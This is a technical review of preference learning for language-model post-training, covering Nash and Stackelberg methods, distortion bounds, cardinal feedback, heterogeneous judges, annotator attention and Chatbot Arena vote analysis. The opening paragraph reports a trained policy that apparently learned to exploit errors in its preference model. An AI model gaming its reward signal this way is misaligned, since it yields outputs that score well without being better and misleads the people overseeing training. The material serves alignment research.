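Training makes estimation errors worse, because the policy moves towards responses that the preference model overrates. Munos and colleagues may have seen this happen. A policy trained only to beat the reference policy did so 94.3% of the time, less often than a self-play policy did (98.3%). They suspect that the first policy had learned to exploit errors in the preference model.

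Formenti and colleagues propose using the same tendency to find errors for people to correct. They train five preference models on separate data and treat disagreement between them as a sign that they may be wrong. Two language models then play a Stackelberg game, in which the players move in turn. The Leader writes a response, and the Follower reads it and writes an alternative that makes the five models disagree as much as possible. The Leader learns to write responses that keep this disagreement low. People would then label the comparisons that cause the most disagreement.

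In the tests, a language model supplied the "true" preferences in place of people. Disagreement among the five models was a useful warning sign of errors. Their average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and 59.4% in the tenth with the most. The researchers then flagged comparisons whose disagreement exceeded a level that only 10% of the untrained models' comparisons reached. After training, 9.6% of all generated comparisons were both flagged and wrong, up from 4.4%.

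This gain is per generated comparison, but human labels are the scarcer resource. Of the flagged comparisons from the trained models, 29.7% were errors. For the untrained models, 34.3% of all comparisons were errors and, by the figures above, so were about 44% of the flagged ones. Labelling flagged comparisons from the untrained models would therefore have found more errors per label. Correcting the errors found by the trained models could still be more useful, but Formenti and colleagues have not yet retrained the preference models to test this.

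The Leader also performed well on its own. Its responses won 54.9% of the judging model's comparisons against those of a Nash-trained policy, although the Leader was trained only to avoid disagreement. The test was small, with 500 prompts and models of 1.5 billion parameters.

An earlier method, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), optimises preferences directly by having two policies take turns. The Leader responds first, then the Follower sees that response and tries to write one that people prefer. In the 60% cycle, the Follower can always answer with the output that beats the Leader's, so neither policy needs to randomise.

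### Small gains for many, large losses for a few

A win rate counts how many people prefer an output and ignores how strongly. Suppose 60 of 100 people find A better than B by 1 point on their own scales, and the other 40 find A worse by 10 points. If everyone picks the output they like better, A wins 60% of the time and is the von Neumann winner, even though choosing A over B lowers the average score by 3.4 points.

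The standard recipe has the same problem, because it also learns only from comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that no method using only comparisons can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss of average score than Nash learning. The worst case for the standard recipe is about twice as bad even without a KL penalty, and can be far worse with one. The next section covers the losses that remain.

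The other main objection is that a majority can always outvote a minority. Nash learning mixes outputs when preferences form a cycle, but not merely because people disagree. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the von Neumann winner always produces A, and the other 49% never get what they want. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that the policy would reverse completely if just over 1% of people switched sides.

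The KL penalty softens this only when votes are very close. With τ = 0.008 and a reference policy that produces both responses equally often, the equilibrium policy produces a response with 51% support 78% of the time. At 60% support, the figure is over 99.99%.

### Giving each group a share

Kim and colleagues propose that a policy should produce each response roughly in proportion to the share of people who like it best. They assume that each person has a consistent ranking, although the population as a whole may not.

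Pairwise comparisons do not identify the share of people who like each response best. If half of people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50 and nobody likes B best. If half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair again splits 50–50, but half of people like B best.

The comparisons do set an upper limit on the share of people who like each response best. Everyone who likes A best picks A in every comparison, so their share cannot exceed A's lowest win rate against any other response. Kim and colleagues' policy produces each response in proportion to this limit. When 51% of people prefer A to B, it produces A 51% of the time. In the 60% cycle, every limit is 40%, so it produces each response a third of the time, as Nash learning does.

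Proportionality has a drawback when one response beats all the others, because the policy still produces the others some of the time. In the earlier example, where A beats both B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the limits are 60%, 40% and 25%. The policy produces A only 48% of the time, and it produces C, which loses to both others, 20% of the time. No method can be proportional and also always produce the response that beats every other, because that would leave nothing for people with a different favourite. Proportional shares make most sense for matters of taste, because on factual questions the policy will often give a wrong answer if 30% of people prefer it.

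Kim and colleagues added a setting that gradually shifts the policy towards the response with the highest limit. They tested it on 100,000 pairwise comparisons drawn from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The middle column shows the win rate against a film chosen at random. The last column is for the group that the policy served worst. It shows the probability of that group's favourite film divided by the group's share of the population, so 1 would be perfect proportionality.

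| Method | Win rate | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional, shifted fully to the top film | 77.8% | 0 |

The proportional approach also makes it harder for a group to gain by misreporting its preferences. On average, misreporting raised the probability of the group's favourite film by 6.1 percentage points under the standard recipe and 1.2 points under Nash learning. The gain was below 0.1 points under the proportional method with a slight shift towards the top film.

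With a three-billion-parameter language model, the trade-off was clear when simulated people chose between ten colours. The proportional policy beat the original model 61.6% of the time. DPO beat the original model 85.7% of the time but left at least one group with almost nothing. The differences were much smaller on ordinary prompts, where GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons. When the groups wanted different levels of expertise, the proportional policy won 76.1% of the time and DPO 77.0%. The worst-served group got 0.14 of its proportional share under the proportional policy and 0.13 under DPO. GPT-4.1 also classified which group each response suited, and Kim and colleagues think errors in this step hid part of the trade-off.

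## Post-training on unlimited comparisons and still choosing the wrong model

Post-training is the stage in which engineers train a language model on feedback, after it has learned from large amounts of text. When the feedback consists of comparisons, it shows which output is better but not by how much, even if the comparisons contain no errors. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that this limitation can lead to a model far worse than the best one available, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons from one consistent person.

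### Choosing among abilities the model already has

Zhao and colleagues describe a language model as a set of m strategies and a rule for choosing between them. One strategy might be to answer directly, and another to work slowly and check each step. The model sorts each question into one of a limited number of bins, which stand for its internal representations. It uses the same strategy, or the same random mixture of strategies, for every question in a bin. Post-training can change the sorting and the choice of strategy, but it adds no new strategies. This is a simplification, but it has some support from earlier studies, which found that models already show some reasoning behaviours before post-training.

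For any question, the judge can compare two strategies' answers and always picks the one with the higher score. Training aims for the highest average score over all questions. Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election in which the questions are voters and the strategies are candidates. Each bin is like an electoral district because all its voters get the same winner.

### Three questions and three strategies

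Suppose a model puts three questions in one bin and has to use a single strategy for all of them. The scores below are one numerical version of an example by Zhao and colleagues.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total score | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that awards points by rank, here two for first place, one for second and none for last. A wins with 4 points, although C has the highest total score. The standard recipe also picks A, because fitted Bradley–Terry scores follow the number of wins. Nash learning picks A too, because A beats each of the others on two of the three questions. C is a compromise candidate that never comes first but does fairly well on every question.

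A better method could not reliably fix this. If C scored 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the learner would see the same comparison results, but C's total would be 1.7 and A would be the right choice.

If the model could distinguish the three questions, comparisons would be enough. It would use A for the first two questions and B for the third, for a total of 3. The size of the differences matters only because the model has to make the same choice for several questions.

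### A loss that grows with the number of strategies

Distortion is the best achievable average score divided by the trained model's average score. By Theorem 3.3, for every pretrained model and training method, some goal makes the distortion at least of order √m. This holds even if every score lies between 0 and 1 and the scores of all strategies on each question add up to 1.

The proof works as follows for 100 strategies:

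1. Divide the questions into ten groups so that every bin contains about the same number from each group, however the model sorts them. A random division achieves this if there are enough questions.
2. Let strategy 1 be the best for every question in group 1, strategy 2 for group 2, and so on. The remaining strategies follow in a fixed order. Give these rankings to the training method, which produces a model.
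3. In each bin, find one of the ten strategies that the model uses at most 10% of the time. There must be one, because the ten probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.
4. Now choose the scores. For the questions in the bin where this neglected strategy is best, give it a score of almost 1 and the others almost 0. For all other questions, give every strategy a score of about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

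The trained model's average score is then at most about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. A model that always used the neglected strategy in each bin would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the ratio is about 51. Picking one of the 100 strategies at random would average 0.01, so even with unlimited comparisons, the trained model scores less than twice as much as random choice.

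### How realistic the worst case is

In the proof, the scores are chosen based on which model the method produced. The proof therefore shows that no method can guarantee a good result for every goal, but it doesn't show how often a method will fail on the goals engineers actually have.

The goal in the proof is also odd because the groups are random, so two almost identical questions may need different strategies, with nothing in their wording to indicate which. Real questions often give clues. For example, a model can easily tell a maths puzzle from a request for a poem and put them in different bins. If one strategy is best for every question in a bin, comparisons will identify it. Serious losses occur only when questions look alike to the model, need different strategies and differ greatly in importance.

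In the full theorem, the worst case behind the √m bound needs at least m × (log of the number of ways the model can sort questions + the number of bins) questions, leaving out constants. A model with seven billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^(112 billion) settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 78 billion. With 100 strategies and relatively few bins, about eight trillion equally common questions would therefore be enough to guarantee the bound. There are far more possible prompts than that, since Zhao and colleagues count every variation of a maths problem as a separate question. But if the same strategy suits all the variations, they behave like a single question, and the effective number of questions is much smaller.

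### What noisy answers reveal

People's mistakes can help because they are more frequent when two answers are closer in quality. Under the logistic link, people pick the better answer 69% of the time when the gap is 0.8 and 50.2% of the time when it is 0.008, so unlimited repeated comparisons would reveal the size of each gap. Earlier work used this to show that the standard recipe can find the best policy.

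Zhao and colleagues object that nobody can verify that error rates track the strength of preferences, and that the learner would need to know the exact relationship in advance. They also prove that another natural form of noise does not help. In this version, the probability of picking A over B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A person chooses the higher-scoring option 90% of the time whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.009 and 0.001. The choices therefore determine the ratio of the scores on each question but not whether the question matters. Theorem 3.4 shows that distortion can then be of order m, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is larger than the previous one because the scores on each question no longer have to add up to 1, so on some questions they can be close to 0 whichever strategy the model uses.

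This formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the score replaced by its logarithm. Both versions therefore fit the same choices perfectly, but the policy with the highest average score can differ between them.

### Why comparisons can penalise backtracking

Zhao and colleagues argue that cautious reasoning strategies are compromise candidates like C. Their main example is backtracking, where a model rechecks earlier steps for mistakes. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify the backtracking in answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and it classified the vast majority as serving no purpose. They infer that a model cannot predict when backtracking will help, so it has to backtrack often or hardly at all.

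They then took 50 maths and reasoning questions and selected two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the judge, preferred the one without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, whether it was given standard instructions for human labellers or a short instruction to pick the better response.

Suppose direct answering and backtracking both solve 70% of questions, backtracking alone solves another 20%, and neither solves the remaining 10%. A judge who prefers correct answers, and shorter ones when both are right or both are wrong, picks the direct answer, which is shorter, 80% of the time. Backtracking therefore loses most comparisons even though it is right 90% of the time and direct answering only 70%.

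The experiment supports only part of this argument. The researchers used only pairs in which both answers were correct, which left out the cases where backtracking has an advantage. They also used a model instead of human judges, and they did not train a model on the resulting preferences to see whether it backtracked less.

One remedy is to tell judges to declare a tie unless one answer is much better. In the example above, backtracking would win every comparison that was not a tie. This rule works when success is close to all-or-nothing, but it discards smaller differences in quality. A more general remedy is to collect some numerical ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps distortion below a constant by asking each voter for a number of ratings proportional to (log m)². Each question is a voter in their analogy, so the total number of ratings could still be large.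 They leave open how to collect ratings that measure the true score well.

### Asking how much better an answer is

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue for cardinal feedback with a simpler theorem. They prove that no method using only comparisons can always choose the model a developer would prefer overall.

Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another improves the style of two other answers, with each improvement worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far more valuable. If the medical correction were worth only 0.1, the comparisons would be the same, but the second model would be better. This example proves that no method using only these comparisons can choose the better model in both cases, but unlike Theorem 3.3, it does not show how large the loss must be.

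The problem arises only if training must trade off one answer against another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and 27% had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss fell. This is consistent with trade-offs, but imperfect generalisation could also cause it.

To measure the size of improvements, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They used money because an improvement worth $5 should be as valuable as five improvements worth $1 each. The labellers gave more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from two public datasets. No money changed hands. The labellers reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison, which would add 8 to 13 cents to the cost of a $1.30 judgement. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by that person's standard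 deviation to put them on a common scale.

Their training method, cardinal DPO, adjusts the policy so that the difference between two responses' log-ratios, multiplied by β, matches the stated amount. They tested it in three ways:

- **Two models that differ on three prompts.** Labellers judged each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO put more weight on a preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83%.
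- **Simulated judgements.** A reward model supplied the exact size of each improvement for training a seven-billion-parameter language model. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average score than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000.
- **The labellers' own amounts.** With the same language model, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time on new examples, against 51.1% for DPO. When larger amounts counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On differences of style, DPO did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%.

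The first test is the most direct because people stated their overall preference. The simulated test favours cardinal feedback because its magnitudes are exact. With real amounts, the gains were smaller, and on the unweighted measure both methods stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Whether people can judge magnitudes

The usual reply is that people report magnitudes unreliably. They may use a scale differently from one another, change their standards during a session, or get tired.

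To check their data, Whitfill and Slocum compared the score gaps implied by each trained policy with held-out amounts. The squared error was 56% lower for cardinal DPO than for DPO. This suggests that the amounts contain real information, though part of the difference may arise because DPO was not trained on their scale. They also take the fact that the amounts do not follow a logistic distribution as evidence against Bradley–Terry. That inference is weak because Bradley–Terry describes random variation in choices about the same pair, not how score gaps vary across pairs.

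Rough magnitudes can be enough when the stakes differ widely. In the medical example, a labeller could understate the correction tenfold and overstate both style improvements tenfold, and the first model would still win 10 to 4. When the improvements have similar value, magnitudes add less information and errors in them matter more.

Graded comparisons are a compromise in which a judge says, for example, whether one response is slightly or much better than the other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits these grades with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, instead of assigning each grade an arbitrary number of points. On new data, its predictions came within one grade of the judge's answer about 85% of the time. Grades still have to be comparable across prompts, but a judge may use "much better" for both a corrected spelling mistake and a corrected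 medical dose.

### The Borda count over hidden differences

The comparison to an election is more literal when the judges are different people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, including the judge's identity, mood and the instructions they followed. They proved that if judges compare all pairs equally often, standard training ranks outputs by their Borda count, which here is the average probability of beating another output.

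In their example, a chatbot that advises on college admissions learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer other content, but the information matters a great deal to the rest.

The Borda count ranks outputs by their average score if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, under a mild further condition. It can go wrong when some outputs divide people more than others, as the grant information does. In general, even unlimited anonymous comparisons cannot identify which output has the higher average score.

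Siththaranjan and colleagues also examined a real dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on it and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. Judging responses by the low end of the range cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method did not require knowing which instructions each labeller had followed.

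### How noise limits the loss when people differ

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculated the worst-case distortion when each person's choices are noisy. They assume that scores run from 0 to 1 and that each person picks the better output with a probability given by the logistic curve applied to b × the score gap. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

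The minimum distortion is about 2.5 for b = 5 and about 10 for b = 20. Unlike the bound of Zhao and colleagues, it does not grow with the number of options. As b approaches zero, it approaches 1, meaning no loss, because the probability of a pick becomes almost linear in the score gap. But the choices are then close to random, so a learner would need a huge number of them.

These are again worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up, co-authored by Haghtalab, whose title describes the standard recipe as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

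### What direct alignment has to discard

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO and examines what a learner could do with more information about the judges. In one example, three types of readers, all equally common, score summaries by length.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
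| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Under the logistic link, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks it first even though it has the lowest average score. The lead is tiny, so a policy trained with a strong KL penalty would hardly favour the medium summary.

To see how much the choice of pairs matters, Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for groups of respondents to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top choice for 136 of them.

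Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the ranking by average score, but knowing which pairs of judgements came from the same person makes an approximate correction to DPO possible. An exact correction is possible if one reader of each type judges every pair, because a unanimous vote depends on the sum of their score gaps:

P(all pick A) / P(all pick B) = exp(sum of the readers' score gaps between A and B)

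For the long and medium summaries, the gaps are 3, −1 and −1, which add up to 1, so the long summary wins 73% of unanimous votes. This is the same rate as with a single reader who prefers it by 1 point. But the three readers agree only 9% of the time, so each usable label would take about 32 judgements, or $41 at $1.30 per judgement.

Shirali and colleagues proved that this waste is unavoidable for methods that train the policy directly on such data. When there are more than three types of reader and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, any loss function that leads to the correct policy must ignore every pair on which the readers disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but takes more training and memory.

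Using only unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the true average score from 67.4% to 71.7% in a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of reader. The researchers resampled the simulated votes on each pair until they were unanimous, so the comparison does not account for the extra judgements people would have to make.

### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps the comparisons anonymous and adds an assumption about how people differ. It first shows that standard training gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Under certain conditions, a person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they pick the first output. The weight is 0.24 for someone who picks it 60% of the time and 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time.

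Aouad and colleagues assume that people's scores for each output are spread symmetrically around the average. The output with the higher average score then wins more than half of its comparisons, so the majority reliably shows which output has the higher average, but the size of the majority doesn't reliably show by how much. The sign estimator chooses scores that put the winner ahead in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the margin. As Kallus did with RSPO, they replace this count with a smooth curve, which becomes steeper during training. If each person's score is a weighted sum of the output's features, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons.

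The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to another, across 43,834 pairs. Standard training disagreed with the population's average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. The angle between the estimated and true feature weights was 63° with standard training and 41° with the sign estimator. The simulated people did not exactly satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some departure from it. These figures are for 200,000 comparisons, which would cost $260,000 at $1.30 each.

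The sign estimator still fails when preferences are far from symmetric. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 10 points. Under the logistic link, A wins 51% of comparisons, so the sign estimator and standard training both rank A first, even though B's average score is 2.3 points higher.

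## Chatbot Arena votes and the limited attention of human judges

People may split evenly between two answers even though one contains a serious error, because most of them missed it. Learning algorithms normally treat an even split as evidence that the answers are about equally good. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) works out what comparisons measure when judges have limited attention. It also tests one consequence on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one.

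### Attention times the true difference

Here the true score is the one a person would give after taking in everything relevant. Xing's model is

log-odds of picking A over B = default + attention × (true score of A − true score of B)

The logistic curve turns the log-odds into a probability. The default is any tendency to pick A that doesn't depend on the true scores, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or the one with bullet points. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that can differ from pair to pair. If the default is zero and attention is the same for every pair, the model is Bradley–Terry with rescaled scores. Methods that assume one fixed, unknown link, such as Kallus's, do not cover attention that varies between pairs.

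The formula simplifies rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information. Under that theory, attention is inversely proportional to the effort required to gather information.

Suppose two summaries differ by 0.1 in true score and attention is 1. The log-odds of picking the better summary are 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so 52.5% of people pick it. Now suppose two medical answers differ by 2 because one recommends a dangerous dose, but attention is only 0.05 because few people check doses. The log-odds are 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so 52.5% again pick the better answer. Xing calls the first pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Bradley–Terry training estimates a gap of 0.1 for both.

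### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Uneven attention can also put the wrong output first. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Win rate if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

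The majority is right about every pair. When log-odds are small and people compare the pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry training is nearly a least-squares fit. With C's score fixed at 0, it chooses scores a and b for A and B that minimise

(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

The minimum satisfies 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = (8/3)ε and b = (10/3)ε. The fit ranks B above A because B has the higher average win rate. At ε = 0.4, B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, because people easily notice that B is better than C.

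These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A to beat C at least as often as B does. A method that uses a general preference function, such as Nash learning, would still choose A because A beats both B and C. It would err if a default were strong enough to make most judges choose the worse output.

### A cycle test for any score

Wills and colleagues' consistency check for three responses amounts to adding up the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. If a single score and a logistic link explain people's choices, the sum is zero. In the example, the sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε.

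Xing proved that some score reproduces all the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. This test also works when people have compared only some of the pairs, because it includes longer loops.

The data can pass the test even when the fitted score is not the true one. Suppose people give every concise answer a bonus of 0.8 in log-odds. These bonuses cancel around any loop of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. But if attention is 0.5 and a long answer is truly better than a concise one by 1 point, the log-odds of picking the long answer are 0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3, so only 43% of people pick it.

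When the test fails, the log-odds contain a cyclic part that no score can reproduce, while a score can reproduce the rest. In the three-output example, the fit is off by (5/3)ε on each pair, and the cyclic part accounts for 31% of the total sum of squares.

### What training recovers when Bradley–Terry is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues showed that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit to the choice probabilities. They also showed that the model fits if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate distributions. A response's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A response that makes up 20% of winners and 5% of losers scores log 4, or 1.39. Producing the better response by editing the worse one breaks this independence, so Bradley–Terry may not suit such data.

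In a simulation, they trained networks on two sets of choices with the same best-fitting score. One set followed the Bradley–Terry model and the other did not. The table shows the networks' average error in predicting choice probabilities, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Bradley–Terry holds | Bradley–Terry fails |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

Both networks came close to the best-fitting score, but in the second case that score could not reproduce the choices. In Xing's example, the best-fitting score ranks B first.

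The choice of training pairs also affects a reward model's accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy. Two datasets focused on safety gave 74% and 75%, and their comparisons contained less information about the score differences that mattered in the test.

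### Why comparisons cannot separate score from attention

Estimating attention along with the score does not solve the problem. If 60% of people pick A over B, the log-odds are 0.4, and all of these explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | True difference | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
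| B is better, but people like A's format | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Xing proved that for any set of scores and any levels of attention, some set of defaults exactly reproduces every choice probability in a dataset. A larger network or a general preference function therefore cannot identify the true scores, even with unlimited comparisons. A Bayesian prior can favour one explanation, but the comparisons provide no evidence for it over the others.

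Ruling out defaults helps with the ranking. Every clear majority then picks the better output, though the sizes of the differences remain unknown.

### The number of judgements that low attention requires

Even if the learner knows the level of attention and there is no default, deciding which of two outputs is better takes a number of labels of order

1 / (attention² × difference²)

For a true difference of 0.5, this is 4 labels at attention 1 and 400 at attention 0.1. With the constants included, any method of analysis needs at least 10 labels at attention 1 and about 1,000 at attention 0.1 to keep the chance of error below 10%. At $1.30 per judgement, those labels cost about $13 and $1,300.

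Choosing which pairs to ask about does not solve the problem of limited attention. Under plain Bradley–Terry, a label is most informative about a score gap when the expected split is 50–50. In Xing's model, a label at attention 0.1 carries at most a hundredth as much information about the true difference as one at attention 1. A learner that keeps asking about evenly split pairs could therefore use up its labels on differences that people cannot see.

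Raising judges' attention helps a lot by comparison. Doubling it cuts the number of labels needed to a quarter, so a project could pay up to four times as much per judgement without spending more in total.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the cycle test to 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. Xing first removed ties, which were 31% of the votes, and then pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group left had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The 32 scores determine 31 independent gaps, which leaves 43 independent loops to check.

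The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times, with the same number of votes per pair. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them. A single score per chatbot therefore does not fully explain the votes.

The misfit is small, though. After allowing for chance, the best score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For a win rate near 50%, that loss equals an error of about two percentage points. The misfit remained when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair, but the evidence for it was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

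The test does not show that limited attention caused the cycles. Each model's votes come from many visitors and many prompts, and combining votes across either can produce cycles even if every visitor reads every word. The platform also chose which pairs to show. The excess was largest for coding prompts, which take more effort to judge, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.088), and there was no excess for maths prompts. A reward model scores one answer to one prompt, so it may not fail even if scores for whole models do.

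### Near-copies get more decisive votes

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, found that votes between similar models were further from even than the models' scores predict. This seems to contradict the attention account, because votes should be closer to even than predicted if people struggle to tell similar models apart. The paper estimated the factor by which to multiply the score gap between related models, with unrelated models as the baseline.

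| Relation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 non-tied votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. This may be because near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a vote depends on the few details that differ, or because voters have different tastes. The Arena data cannot separate these explanations.

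These multipliers exclude ties, which were more common between versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). Some of the difficulty of comparing versions of one model may therefore show up as ties. Including ties lowers the multiplier for these versions to 1.21.

Bakshi and colleagues could estimate multipliers because they assigned the relations before looking at the votes and fitted only three numbers. Their formula is the same as Xing's without the default. Their finding is therefore evidence against the idea that similarity lowers attention, but it is still consistent with the general model if the few differences between near-copies are easy to notice. The model is hard to refute without a separate measure of attention.

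Correcting for the multipliers barely changed the leaderboard. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know whether a new version of its model beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 votes on direct matchups between the two versions were enough to estimate the new version's win rate to within three percentage points. Votes on matchups with other models left an error of 2.5 points, however many the lab collected.

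### How much of an answer people read

Reading data give more direct evidence of limited attention. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared pairs of chatbot responses whose text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it. They spent at least 0.16 seconds on only 55% of the words. Readers normally skip short, predictable words, so the participants did not necessarily miss 45% of the content. But they skipped more words towards the end, especially in the response they rejected, and often decided before finishing, so they could easily miss an error in the last paragraph.

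Agreement between judges does not show that they read carefully. De Langis and colleagues found that people who agreed had covered 58% of the words, while people who disagreed had covered 57%. Those who disagreed read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed.

Unreliable judges can also change the verdict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The reversals alone do not show which verdict was right.

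### Response times as extra data

The time a person takes to choose is a second measurement that costs almost nothing to record. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person gathers noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the score gap, and the person answers when the evidence reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1, then

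score gap = average choice / average response time

where a choice counts as +1 for A and −1 for B. With a gap of 2, people pick the better option 98.2% of the time and take 0.48 units of time on average. With a gap of 4, they pick it 99.97% of the time and take 0.25 units. Telling these gaps apart with a 5% chance of error takes about 170 choices but only about ten response times, if the model is exact. Sawarni and colleagues proved that, for a score that is a weighted sum of features, the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the scores, while the variance with response times grows only linearly. All the response times in their experiments were simulated.

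Response times can also reveal haste. A careful judge with a threshold of 1 and a gap of 0.2 picks the better option 60% of the time. So does a hasty judge with a threshold of 0.2 and a gap of 1, but the careful judge takes 25 times as long. In this model, however, response times cannot distinguish a hidden difference from a small one. If a careful judge notices only a fifth of a gap of 1, the evidence drifts at a speed of 0.2, so both the choices and the times are the same as for a true gap of 0.2.

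Xing is more optimistic, citing an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars. A single choice provided only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time provided 0.035 bits. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Estimated attention also varied sixfold between people, so the least attentive person would have to give about 36 times as many answers as the most attentive to provide the same information about a small difference. But both bars were fully visible, so the experiment did not test the kind of error that can be hidden in a long answer.

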